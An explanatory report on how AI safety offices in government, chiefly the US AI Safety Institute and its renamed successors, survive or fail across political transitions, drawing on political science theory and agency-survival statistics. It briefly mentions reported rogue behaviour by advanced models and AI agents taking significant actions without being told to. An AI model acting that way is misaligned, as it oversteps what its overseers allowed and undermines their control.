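# How AI safety positions in government survive or fail across political transitions

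## What an AI safety position in government is made of

AI safety is the field concerned with preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, above all from frontier models, the most capable systems at a given time. Since 2023, people who share that concern have won offices, rules, budgets and jobs inside several governments, and in some cases a right to examine companies' models. Any of these can be a foothold, something inside government that gives AI safety concerns lasting influence. Footholds are tested most by political transitions, when the governing party or leader changes and the newcomers can undo what their predecessors built. Internal turnover, when officials come and go under the same leader, can do similar damage.

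In the best-known American case, President Joe Biden signed an executive order, a written instruction from the president to federal agencies, on the safe and trustworthy development of AI in October 2023. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. The Federal Register (2025) lists the AI order between revoked orders on COVID-19 vaccination and sanctions over the West Bank. In the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, Trump later put the total number of revoked orders and memoranda at 78. Three days after the revocation, he told senior officials to end all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI, according to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026).

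Yet the office that the Biden administration set up in 2023 to test frontier models still exists. It began as the US AI Safety Institute ("the US institute" in this report), inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The trade publication MeriTalk describes it as having survived the transition with a changed name and mission. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. Trump made "Super Intelligence" the official term for AI in September 2026, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026).

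The institute survived partly because the closing provisions of Trump's revoking order left intact whatever authority agencies already held by law. An agency doesn't need a presidential order to keep doing what its own statute allows. But Trump also ordered a review of everything officials had done under the revoked orders, with the aim of rescinding or replacing it, so the institute's survival wasn't guaranteed. His officials kept it and renamed it. It is harder to determine how much of it they kept, because an office can lose a good deal without closing.

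### Six parts that can survive separately

An AI safety position in government consists of a legal basis, a mandate and name, money, staff, access to AI companies, and influence on decisions. A position can lose some of these and keep others because different people control them. Legislators approve the money, while a department head can often rewrite the mandate. Employees decide whether to stay. Companies decide who gets access to them unless a law compels them to grant it.

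The legal basis is whatever allows an office to exist or gives a rule its force. The US institute's legal basis has been weak. In June 2026, a bill to establish it in law was still only at the House committee stage, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Its mandate has changed further. MeriTalk summarized the original aim as leading American efforts on AI safety and trust, including the evaluation of advanced models. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute is now the AI industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Its evaluators are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons, assess foreign systems for hidden vulnerabilities, and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.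 Both mandates include testing models for dangerous capabilities. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind the bill, told a hearing that the body had had "many of the same functions" under both presidents.

Money and staff are the easier parts of a position to count. The institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It gained a director in April 2026 but lost him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. This turnover was internal and happened under a president who had chosen to keep the office.

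Access means being able to examine a company's models, ideally before the public can use them. The US institute relies on voluntary agreements, which last only as long as both sides want them. A president can also give access to another agency. On 2 June 2026 Trump, who had earlier scrapped the Biden measures, authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". The NSA was also to set up a channel for developers to submit such models voluntarily for review before release. Klare sees this as part of a turn towards caution, after evidence of rogue behaviour by advanced models and a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic.

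Influence is the hardest part to observe, since it depends on whether decision-makers act on what the office finds. In October 2026 the news site The Information reported a plan to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. They would answer there to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A month later two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the White House had asked institute staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics quoted by ABC News feared that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others expected the institute to gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could be right, since an office close to the president may have more influence but less freedom over what it advises.

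No single sign is a safe guide, either. ABC News also reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research, but that is too broad. In October 2026 its staff co-wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a document from NIST, NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. It lists ten voluntary practices for handling significant actions that AI agents take without being told to. NIST has also released a draft from the institute for public comment until February 2027. The narrower complaint that reached Congress in August was that the institute had stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. That is still a loss for anyone outside government who had relied on those reports.

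### Survival on paper and survival in function

An office survives on paper if it still exists in law or on the organisation chart, and in function if it still has the staff, money, access and influence to do its original work.

A hypothetical Model Testing Office has twelve engineers, agreements with four AI companies and a weekly meeting with the minister. A new government leaves it alone, but within a year nine engineers have resigned and a hiring freeze prevents the office from replacing them. Two companies have let their agreements lapse, and a quarterly memo that nobody answers has replaced the weekly meeting. The office still exists but barely functions. If the new minister had instead closed it on the first day and moved all twelve engineers, with their agreements and weekly meeting, into the defence ministry, the office would appear on a list of abolished bodies even though its work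 continued much as before.

People who agree on every fact about an office can still disagree about whether its "original work" survived, because they may value different parts of that work. Someone who valued the US institute mainly for testing models against weapons risks will think more of it remains in 2026 than someone who valued its broader work on trust.

### Legal forms and what it takes to undo them

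A president can issue an executive order quickly, but the next president can undo it just as quickly. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a report from the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of the US Congress, explains that an order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down, Congress overrides it or a president changes it. A new president can normally change it at once, without consulting anyone. In the report's example, George H. W. Bush ordered most federal contractors in April 1992 to post a notice telling workers that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's revocation in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009, each within a month of taking office. Congress is a much smaller threat to an order. One study cited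 in the report suggests that legislators have modified fewer than 4% of executive orders.

Policies and institutions that officials create under an executive order may outlast the order. In 2007 George W. Bush signed an order on how agencies should use guidance, and the White House budget office issued an accompanying bulletin on good practice. Obama revoked the order but left the bulletin in effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021). The Biden AI order and the US institute are a larger example of this.

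Guidance consists of statements in which an agency explains how it reads the law or intends to use its discretion. It is generally not binding. An agency can issue it without first asking for public comment, and can withdraw it just as easily. Much AI safety policy takes this form or an even looser one, such as the voluntary practices of October 2026. Such policy is quick to produce in a field that changes monthly, but it is also easy for a successor to undo.

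A regulation, by contrast, has the force of law, and an agency needs authority from Congress to make one. The agency must usually publish a proposal, take public comments, publish the final text at least 30 days before it takes effect, and defend it in court if someone sues. Undoing a regulation generally takes the same steps, according to the *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme. Even postponing a rule already published in the Federal Register usually requires the full procedure, though an agency can generally withdraw a final rule before it is published there, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*. Congress can also cancel a rule through a fast-track resolution, which both houses must pass and the president must sign. This is most useful to a new president whose party controls both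 houses.

The form a policy takes can matter more than its content. In 2019 Trump ordered agencies to adopt rules restricting their own use of guidance, and in January 2021 Biden revoked that order and told them to drop the rules. The Department of Energy took public comment before rescinding its rule. Agencies that had made their rules through public comment had reason to take comment again before rescinding them, even if the new president wanted the rules gone sooner.

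A statute is harder to remove, because only a later statute can change it, and a president who likes the existing law can veto the new one. Turning something the executive created into a statute is called codification. Congress codified a series of sanctions on Russia that had begun as executive orders, so a president who wants to end them must now follow the procedure set by Congress. A smaller example of the same limit is Trump's order on the term "Super Intelligence", which changed the wording of federal websites and reports but not existing laws, according to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026). Obernolte wants to codify the US institute for much the same reason, and told the hearing that it was unhealthy for every new administration to start a new agency.

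A statute can keep an office in existence without paying for it. Congress authorizes spending, usually up to some amount, and then appropriates the money in a separate act. Most offices depend on appropriations that last a single year, so an opponent can cut off an office's money by stopping the next appropriation, without repealing anything. Congress can also use appropriations to block something that remains formally in force. In 1943 Franklin Roosevelt issued an order that provided for a Legal Examining Unit in the civil service. Congress was still forbidding the use of any money to set it up in a series of spending acts from 1997 to 2009.

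### The people, and the British difference

The governing leadership chooses political appointees, and they normally leave when it does. Agencies hire career civil servants on merit, and these staff normally stay, with legal protection against dismissal that varies by type of post and length of service. Temporary appointments, which include fellowships, secondments from other employers and term-limited hires, have an end date regardless of who is in power. A small technical office may depend on all three. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited AI experts to join through federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements or collaborations with non-profit organisations. An appointee can raise AI safety in high-level meetings but will probably be gone after the next change of party, while a career scientist may serve under several presidents without taking part in their decisions.

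An incoming US president has roughly 4,000 political posts to fill, reaching several layers down into each department. A change of government in Britain replaces only the ministers and their special advisers, a few hundred people at most. The civil servants beneath them stay, including the most senior official in each department. A British prime minister can also lose office between elections and hand over to a colleague from the same party.

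British offices have less legal protection than these quiet handovers might suggest. A prime minister can create, merge or close most departments without new legislation. Because the government normally commands a majority in the House of Commons, it can also get a statute repealed far more easily than a US president facing a hostile House or Senate. Putting an office in statute therefore protects it less in Britain than in the United States, and its survival depends more on whether ministers still want it.

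### What different kinds of evidence can show

Political theory can explain why a leader might keep what a rival created, or why legislators might try to limit what a successor can do, but it doesn't show how often these predictions come true. Statistical studies of past agencies and orders can show how often, though mostly for formal survival, because archives record when an office closed and seldom when it lost influence. These studies also have difficulty separating cause from effect. Legislators write into law the offices that have broad support, so the support may explain both the statute and the office's long life.

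The documentary record of the Biden AI order allows a finer test, because readers can check which provisions outlived the revocation. Case histories of AI safety bodies give the most direct evidence about function, but they are few and recent. The US institute has been through only one change of party, which is too little to separate the effect of its legal form from the effect of its usefulness to the new administration. Accounts of the institute's inner workings also rely on anonymous former officials. Staff records show who left, which can be quite a different group from the people whom employment law allows a new government to dismiss.

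Fellowship programmes can report where their alumni work, but they have an interest in looking successful, and it is hard to judge someone's influence from a job title. Strategists who disagree about how to build lasting positions mostly reason from the same few cases, often with a stake in the answer. Their arguments are most useful when they include a prediction that a later transition could prove wrong.

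## Theories of why governments keep or undo what their predecessors built

Alexander Hamilton warned in the *Federalist Papers* that a new leader will often reverse a predecessor's work to prove his own worth. Rui de Figueiredo, in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (2001), quotes the warning and complains that later scholars of bureaucracy largely ignored the problem. Those who did study it disagree about why some offices and policies outlast the governments that created them.

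Most of these theorists had in mind agencies that regulate industries or pay out money, so applying their theories to AI takes some inference. One test case is the hypothetical Model Testing Office, which has twelve engineers and voluntary agreements with four AI companies. Its work brings a small benefit to the whole public, but no organised group gains much from it.

### Building for the day you lose power

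The political scientist Terry Moe points out that the winners of a political fight don't own the agency they create, and whoever takes power next can redirect or wreck it. Knowing this, the winners seek political insulation, meaning arrangements that make it hard for later politicians to interfere. Student notes on Moe's 1989 essay *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, archived on Wikisum as *Moe*, quote his list of methods. The winners can write a detailed mandate into law, hire professionals who will defend their own independence, limit the number of political appointees, place the agency somewhere safe in the government, and let courts guard its decisions.

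Moe thinks these protections last because American laws are hard to pass and therefore hard to repeal. A group may hold power only briefly, but what it puts into law during that time tends to stay. Moe and his co-author Caldwell saw that this doesn't work in a parliamentary system, where the next majority can easily repeal the protections.

Insulation also makes an agency worse at its job, since a rigid mandate and complex procedures hinder its staff. Opponents who can't block the agency weaken it further by bargaining for rights to appeal and delay, and for ways for politicians to intervene. When Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the workplace safety regulator, unions won provisions to force it to act, while business won a fragmented structure with a separate research institute. Presidents add a further layer of control because they want to direct the bureaucracy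 from the centre.

On this account, the Testing Office's supporters should want a law that lists its tests and protects its engineers. Companies that dislike the office would ask for the right to dispute its findings and for participation to stay voluntary. But if a minister set up the office without a law, neither side has had to bargain over its structure, and nothing stops a new leader from changing or closing it.

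### When insulation is worth its price

Moe's main examples were agencies created for environmentalists and consumers, who seldom held power. De Figueiredo built a formal model to study what groups that usually win would do.

Two rival groups compete for power over an endless series of periods. In each period, one takes power at random, with fixed odds. The group in power runs its own programme and decides whether to overturn its rival's. Each group gets a benefit of 1 in any period when only its own programme is running, 0 when only its rival's is, and β, a number between 0 and 1, when both are. A benefit in the next period counts for δ times as much as the same benefit now, where δ is also between 0 and 1.

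The groups can keep a truce if each threatens to answer a single betrayal by overturning the other's programme at every later opportunity. Suppose a group holds power with probability p in each period. If it keeps the truce, it gets β in every period. If it breaks the truce, it gets 1 now, but afterwards gets 1 only in the periods when it holds power. The group does at least as well by keeping the truce if β is at least 1 − δ + δp, where δ is its discount factor.

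If δ is 0.9 and the groups are evenly matched, β must be at least 0.55. If one group wins nine times out of ten, that group will keep the truce only if β is at least 0.91, because it has little to fear from revenge. A truce needs both sides, so it is easiest to keep when elections are close, which is the opposite of what Moe's argument would suggest. Each group is restrained by the likelihood that its rival will soon be back in power, not by uncertainty itself, since a truce would be slightly easier to keep if the two groups took turns in power on a fixed schedule.

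De Figueiredo then lets each group insulate its programme the first time it takes power. An insulated programme lasts for ever but keeps only a fraction α of its value. If the rival has already insulated its own programme and will overturn anything unprotected, insulation is worthwhile when α is at least 1 − δ + δp, the same expression as before. With δ again at 0.9, a group that expects to hold power one time in ten would give up as much as 81% of its programme's value to make it permanent, while one that expects to hold power nine times in ten would give up at most 9%.

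The model's surprising result is that weak groups do most of the insulating. Their programmes therefore work worse than those of strong groups, which may seem to confirm that the weak groups deserved to be weak. If the drawbacks of insulation are large enough, no group chooses it.

De Figueiredo gives two historical examples. In 1927 broadcasters, listeners and religious groups all wanted an end to interference between radio stations, and there was no organised opposition. Congress gave the new Federal Radio Commission wide discretion, limited mainly by a duty to serve the public interest. Tariffs were much more partisan. Republicans controlled both houses in eighteen of the thirty Congresses from 1871 to 1931, and Democrats in five. Rates generally rose under Republicans and fell under Democrats. When the Democrats returned to power in the 1930s, they moved control over tariffs from Congress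 to the president to make their cuts last. Both examples fit the model, but de Figueiredo chose them to illustrate it, and his list of tariff acts includes a Republican cut in 1909.

For the Testing Office, β depends on what it tests. Rival parties may both want to know whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, so a new government might keep that work even if no law required it. They may agree much less about tests for political bias. Insulation would have a serious drawback, because a list of tests fixed in law would soon be out of date. Only people who expected to be out of power most of the time would accept that. If advocates of AI safety expect to be, they have the strongest reason to push for a rigid law, even though rigidity would particularly harm this kind of office.

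### Procedures that bind later officials

Lawmakers also have to worry that an agency will drift from the bargain that created it. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast explain in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989) why this is hard for them to correct afterwards. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president want different policies and settle on a compromise, but the agency then carries out something closer to what the president wanted. A new law to restore the compromise needs the president's signature, and the president has no reason to sign. A president can also cause such a shift deliberately, by replacing the head of the agency or issuing an order, so Congress has more reason than the president to set limits in advance.

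Procedure is one way lawmakers can protect a policy from their successors. If an agency must announce its plans, take comments and compile a record, the groups that backed the original law have time to object before anything changes. McCubbins and colleagues call this oversight by "fire alarm", because legislators can wait for complaints instead of watching the agency themselves. Procedure can also favour one side through the burden of proof. A drug company must prove that its product is safe before selling it, while a regulator who wants to keep a chemical off the market must prove that it is dangerous. Lawmakers can use such rules to "stack the deck" for the groups they meant to help, even long after leaving office.

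Using procedure to control agencies doesn't always work. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, a study of a reform to how Medicare pays doctors, found that the agency in charge responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to the intended beneficiaries. Wiseman and Wright (2018) argue that two Supreme Court decisions, *State Farm* and *Chevron*, largely eroded the power of procedure to control agencies, though the Court has since overruled *Chevron*. According to Wikisum's notes on a later essay, Moe objects that McCubbins and colleagues describe a cooperative bargain and neglect the losers, on whom the majority imposes the result.

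The Testing Office makes no rules, so few procedures would slow it down. A new minister could drop a whole category of tests with a phone call, and perhaps only the engineers and the four companies would know. McCubbins and colleagues also argue that an agency without the means to gather its own information depends more on well-organised interests. Since the office relies on the companies for access to their models, it would probably come to favour the tests the companies prefer.

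### Reforms that create their own defenders

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik uses policy feedback, the way a policy changes the politics that follow it, to explain why some highly praised reforms last while others quietly unravel. He argues that a reform lasts if it breaks up the arrangements that supported the old policy and leads people to make plans and investments that they would lose if it were undone.

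Airline deregulation is his clearest example of a successful reform. In 1978 Congress voted to abolish the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had shielded airlines from competition. According to *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008), some of the carriers that had gained most from the old rules went bankrupt, while new airlines appeared and companies invested in new route systems. Passengers never needed to organise to protect the reform, because the industry soon had a stake in it and the agency that might have defended the old rules was gone.

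The Tax Reform Act of 1986 aimed to make the tax code simpler and more neutral, but did not change the rules for passing tax bills. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), point out that George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when the act passed, pushed for new corporate loopholes once he became president. Lobbyists could still seek special provisions from Congress as they had before, and the tax code filled up with them again.

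Thinly spread benefits are another common cause of failure. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s set out to concentrate money on about a dozen distressed cities. By the time Congress passed it, 227 congressional districts were eligible for the same total sum. No recipient got enough money to make the programme worth defending, and within a few years the government had merged it into another funding scheme. The Civilian Conservation Corps, which gave work to unemployed young men from 1933, had only short-term funding and no solid institutional home. It lost its purpose when those men went into the army and the factories during the Second World War.

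If policy feedback theory is right, the Testing Office has poor odds of surviving a change of government. Few voters will notice a disaster that didn't happen, and fewer will credit the office's twelve engineers with preventing it. Its most likely defenders are the companies it tests, if they come to value a government test result they can show to customers, or plan their releases around the tests. Other government departments might also defend it if they relied on its findings to decide which models to buy. But if the office depends mainly on the companies for support, it may survive by avoiding the findings they would least like to see.

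### Reputation and allies

In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), Daniel Carpenter studied agencies that gained autonomy no legislature had planned to give them. He calls an agency autonomous when it keeps acting on its own wishes without being checked or reversed by politicians, interest groups or courts. He examines how the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture came to make new policies of their own between 1862 and 1928.

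He traces their autonomy to reputations and networks. An agency has a strong reputation when outsiders believe that it can do something valuable that others can't do as well. Its networks are its officials' ties to many kinds of supporters. A politician who overrules such an agency annoys several groups at once, some of them probably in the politician's own party. Autonomy is different from discretion, the freedom that a superior grants and can take back, although Caughey and Chatfield (2024) note that formal models tend to equate the two.

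Such agencies were exceptions. The political scientist Stephen Skowronek, commenting on Carpenter's book, describes "scattered pockets" of autonomy within the executive branch. These agencies were also whole departments, whereas a testing office is more likely to be a small unit inside one. Legal Planet's *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron?* (2012) suggests that the same process may occur within part of a large agency, such as its air pollution division, but offers this as a question for research.

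Carpenter's is the most encouraging of these theories for the Testing Office, because it suggests the office could survive on its reputation without a law or a large constituency. If the engineers found a serious flaw that a company had missed, ministers, security officials and perhaps the company itself would have a reason to keep them. But a reputation takes time to build, and much of the office's would belong to twelve people who could leave. Confidential results would improve its reputation only among people allowed to read them. And if an intelligence agency learned to run the same tests, the office would no longer be their only source.

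### The democratic objection to insulation

Voters who change their government can reasonably expect its policies to change too. Insulation is an attempt to prevent that, and Moe wrote openly of a group's need to protect its agency from "the dangers of democracy". De Figueiredo's result strengthens this democratic objection to insulation, because the groups with the most reason to insulate are those that voters least often put in power.

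Stephenson (2008), in *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, argues that moderately insulating agencies from presidential control can bring policy closer to what the majority wants. Presidents respond to the majority, but almost all of them end up on one side of it. Suppose that the majority wants a policy at 0 on some scale, presidents alternate between wanting −10 and +10, and agency officials want 6. Policy is always 10 away from what the majority wants if presidents have full control, and 6 away if officials do. If policy lands halfway between the president and the officials, it alternates between −2 and 8, which is 5 away on average.

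If the officials in the example wanted 30, however, the majority would do better with full presidential control. Stephenson's argument also supports only moderate insulation, and it is less persuasive when voters have just elected someone who promised to abolish the policy. The argument applies better to an office that tests and reports than to one that regulates, because ministers can read a finding and still decide to do nothing. But once other laws attach consequences to the findings, such as a ban on selling a model that fails, insulating the testers takes a decision away from elected leaders.

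### Where the theories disagree

If an American version of the Testing Office got a secure basis in law but no new allies, Moe would expect it to last. Patashnik would expect its funding and influence to shrink even if the law stayed the same. Larger agencies sometimes absorb smaller ones. *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2019) notes that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency lost its separate identity in 1999, when the State Department took over its functions. One case can't settle whether insulation makes absorption less likely, but statistical studies of agency lifespans test this directly.

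An office with an excellent reputation and no basis in law should be in danger according to Moe, but fairly safe according to Carpenter. In de Figueiredo's model, its survival depends on whether the next government gains enough from a truce and expects its rivals to return to power.

The theories also conflict over how much detail a law should contain. In Moe's theory, political winners want detailed laws that constrain their successors. But the officials Carpenter describes earned their reputations partly by doing things nobody had told them to do. A law that lists required tests might keep engineers checking for known dangers but leave them little time to look for new ones.

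The theories also differ on what happens when a new leader comes from the same party. For Moe and de Figueiredo, the threat comes mainly from a rival group, so an office should be fairly safe when power passes to a colleague. Policy feedback gives no reason to expect this. Bush belonged to the administration that passed the 1986 tax reform, and he still helped to undo it.

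## Statistical studies of how long agencies, programmes and executive orders last

For a long time, the standard view was that government agencies almost never close. In *Are Government Agencies Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. Only 27 of the 1923 agencies, about 15%, had disappeared. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out that this comparison misses any agency that both opened and closed between those years, such as one that lasted from 1930 to 1960. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the departments, which may have been less durable.

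Lewis followed 426 federal agencies that began between 1946 and 1997, using the *United States Government Manual* and its appendix of defunct bodies. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended, which is 59%, although the article gives the figure as 62%.

### Measuring risk year by year

The share of agencies that ended is a crude measure, because an agency created in 1950 could have closed at any point over 47 years, while one created in 1995 had existed for only two. Researchers therefore estimate a hazard rate, the chance that a body ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. Suppose a government opens 100 offices at once and ten close in the first year. The hazard rate for that year is 10%. If 18 of the remaining 90 close in the second year, the rate is 20%, and if nine of the remaining 72 close in the third, it is 12.5%. The rate is higher in the third year than in the first, even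 though fewer offices closed, because fewer were still open.

Lewis's data include 251 endings over 6,550 combined years of agency life, an average risk of about 3.8% a year. He used a Cox model, a regression that estimates how much each circumstance multiplies the risk of ending without assuming how that risk changes with an agency's age. The risk was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one who held office when the agency began. Given the average, that is roughly 5% a year rather than 3%. At those rates, 81 of every 100 agencies would survive a four-year term under a president from a different party, compared with 89 under a president from the same party.

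The risk was also about twice as high under unified government, when one party held both the presidency and Congress. Agencies faced the highest risk when they had been created under one party's unified control and the other party then gained unified control. Lewis's coefficients imply that their risk was about 2.8 times what it would have been if the first party had kept control. A new majority in the House of Representatives had no clear effect by itself.

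Lewis found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end in any year as those created by executive action. Kaufman had found no such difference. Lewis's result fits Moe's view that law protects what political winners build. But Lewis also saw a problem for Moe's view, since a carefully designed structure can't restrain later politicians if they can end the agency. He examined the durability of insulated agencies in *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*.

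### Risk and age

The economist Anthony Downs thought that agencies become safer with age because they build ties with the groups they serve. Theories of insulation imply that agencies become less safe with age, since founders can best protect an agency while they still hold power. Carpenter and Lewis (2004) argued in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that the risk of termination first rises and then falls as an agency ages.

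In their model, a politician creates an agency without knowing whether it will be unusually prone to blunders or disobedience. She can learn only from incidents, which are rare. She keeps a running total of the harm they cause her and subtracts what an average agency would have caused by the same age:

S(t) = Z(t) − λt

Here Z(t) is the total harm after t years, and λ is the average agency's harm per year. She closes the agency the first time S(t) passes a threshold. The threshold is higher than the cost of closure because she can't undo a closure and may learn more by waiting. If λ is 2 and the threshold is 10, an agency that has caused 21 units of harm in five years has an S of 11, and she closes it. One that has caused 15 units has an S of 5 and survives. Few agencies reach the threshold in their first year. The worst reach it over the next several years, and those that remain are mostly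 sound.

Carpenter and Lewis tested this on 398 agencies from Lewis's data, of which 227 had ended. The risk did rise and then fall, but the timing of the peak is uncertain. They give five years in their abstract and twelve in their conclusion. In one test, the increase in risk from year one to year five was statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. If the pattern holds for the US institute, founded in 2023, its most dangerous years will start around 2028, just before a new president takes office.

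In the model, a politician must either keep the agency as it is or close it. This leaves out the option of changing the agency, which is important for AI safety because a president who can rename an office, replace its director and rewrite its mandate has less reason to close it.

Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to be closed when the government ran a large deficit, even though politicians usually defend closures as a way to save money. Closing an agency initially costs money for severance pay, a replacement and sometimes concessions to its supporters. The estimated effect shrank when they controlled for the number of new agencies the government was creating, so it is only modest evidence that tight budgets protect offices.

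### Programmes and Congress

An agency can outlive many of its programmes, so tracking programmes comes closer to measuring whether its work continues. Berry, Burden and Howell followed all 2,059 federal programmes that began between 1971 and 2003. According to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, programmes were often cut back, altered or eliminated, and more often when control of Congress passed from one party to the other. Programme terminations jumped in Ronald Reagan's first year as president.

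For agencies, by contrast, Lewis found that the president's party mattered more clearly than a change in the House majority. Annual appropriations may explain the difference. If so, a midterm election could threaten the budget of an AI safety office that the sitting president supports.

### Executive orders

Very few researchers have studied how long executive orders last. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, applied survival analysis to revocations between 1937 and 2013. She found, as she had predicted, that presidents were more likely to revoke the orders of predecessors whose views were far from their own. She also found that orders from periods of unified government were more vulnerable, which she had expected because the presidents who signed them had less need to compromise.

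Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, extended her data to January 2021 and corrected some errors. They report in their supplement that the original data credited 65 revocations to the wrong president. One Reagan order from 1986 accounted for about 23% of all revocations. It cancelled more than 360 orders that the White House called obsolete or inactive, so they had remained in force only formally. With the corrected data, adding or removing control variables could reverse the direction of most of the main estimates. The effect of disagreement between presidents was the most robust.

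Lowande and Poznansky examined whether a president revoked an order during the next full presidential term. On average, the chance was 11%. It was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the order dated from a period of unified government. Presidents never revoked 74% of the nearly 6,500 non-ceremonial orders. These averages include many routine orders on subjects such as public land and federal pay, so they probably understate the risk of revocation for a prominent order on a disputed subject.

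How easily an order's effects can be reversed also matters. Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents revoked 21% of orders with consequences that are hard to reverse, such as selling land, moving property or assigning staff to a particular purpose, and 30% of orders whose effects a successor can easily stop. An order that only sets up a task force usually belongs in the second group, because task force members typically just meet and make recommendations. By the same logic, an order to build a testing laboratory would be harder to reverse than an order to write a report on testing. But Lowande and Poznansky classified orders by their text, often by keywords in the title, and assumed that officials carried the orders out.

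According to *Between Two Fires*, presidents later altered half of the executive orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some orders falling into more than one group. They made fewer changes when they faced a hostile or united Congress or strong public disapproval.

None of these datasets includes 2025, which seems unlike any year they cover. In their first years in office, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Donald Trump revoked 11 of Obama's. In January 2025, Trump revoked 78 orders and memoranda. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier counts leave out memoranda. Even so, predictions of the next transition based on the older averages may be too optimistic.

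### Successors from the same party

Presidents also undo the work of their own side, though Moe and de Figueiredo saw the main threat in a rival group. Lowande and Poznansky found that most revocations of executive orders came from presidents of the same party as the one who had signed the order. In 29% of cases, the president who had signed the order revoked it. Many of these revocations were probably routine replacements, so they don't show that a president's own party threatens an order as much as the opposing party does. Lewis estimated that a new administration raised an agency's risk of termination by about a quarter, apart from the effect of party, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

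British evidence more clearly links the ending of agencies to individual politicians. Survival models of the UK executive agencies that carry out government work, covering 1989 to 2012, suggest that ministers try to make their mark by ending agencies created by earlier ministers, who may well be from the same party. The effect was stronger for agencies that received a lot of media attention. Poor performance against targets did not make an agency more likely to be ended, and replacement agencies performed no better than the ones they replaced. Agencies that depended less on the government budget were somewhat less likely to be ended.

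These results cast some doubt on the hope that an office can survive by doing good work. Carpenter's theory of reputation doesn't quite predict that good work is enough, because it also requires allies in several camps. A well-known office without such allies may be an especially tempting target for a minister who wants to be noticed.

### What counts as a death

All these estimates depend on how researchers define an ending. Lewis counted an agency as ended if the government had abolished it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions had all changed. In the second case, some of its staff and work might continue elsewhere. He didn't count an agency as ended if it had only changed its name or moved whole into a larger body.

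In 1995, Republicans in Congress abolished the Bureau of Mines, eliminating its staff and most of its work. They also ended the National Biological Service as a separate body, but most of its people and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* still lists the service among the terminated agencies in Lewis's study. Greasley and Hanretty (2016), who studied terminations under parliamentary government, distinguish ending an agency from ending a policy because an agency's work can continue after the agency is abolished.

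The US institute has changed its name twice while remaining inside NIST. By Lewis's rule, it is one agency that has survived for about three years. A researcher who treated each new name as a new agency would count three agencies and two deaths over the same period. Neither result is much evidence of how well the office works. Lewis would record a death if the White House took over the whole office under another name and with different functions, even if every engineer kept testing the same models. An office like this might not appear in his data, because he excluded research institutions and any unit too small for the *Government Manual*.

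Errors of this kind could distort the estimated effect of a change of party. If hostile presidents are more likely than friendly ones to redirect offices, a rule that ignores redirection will understate the danger they pose. Lewis acknowledged that the share of agencies lost could be even higher if he counted those whose mission had changed beyond recognition. Carpenter and Lewis did not count an agency as closed if it still existed but had lost its budget or effectiveness. They considered such cases rare and thought that deep budget cuts often came before a formal closure. That may be right for agencies large enough to have their own entry in a government directory, but a small technical office can lose its ability to work when a few people resign, and it may remain open for years afterwards.

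### Does a statute protect an office, or only show that it was popular?

Statutory agencies tend to have broader support, so Lewis's finding that they are half as likely to end does not show that codifying an office would halve its risk. Suppose that well-supported offices have a 2% chance of ending each year and poorly supported ones a 6% chance, whatever their legal form. If 90% of statutory offices have good support, their average risk is 2.4%. If only 30% of offices that began by executive action have good support, their average risk is 4.8%. Statutory offices in this example are half as likely to end, even though their legal form has no effect on their risk.

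Neither Lewis nor Carpenter and Lewis could measure support well enough to rule this out. They accounted for which party was in power and whether an agency had its own budget line, but not for who was willing to defend the agency. Carpenter and Lewis noted that tracking interest-group support might need more than 6,500 observations, one for each year of each agency's life.

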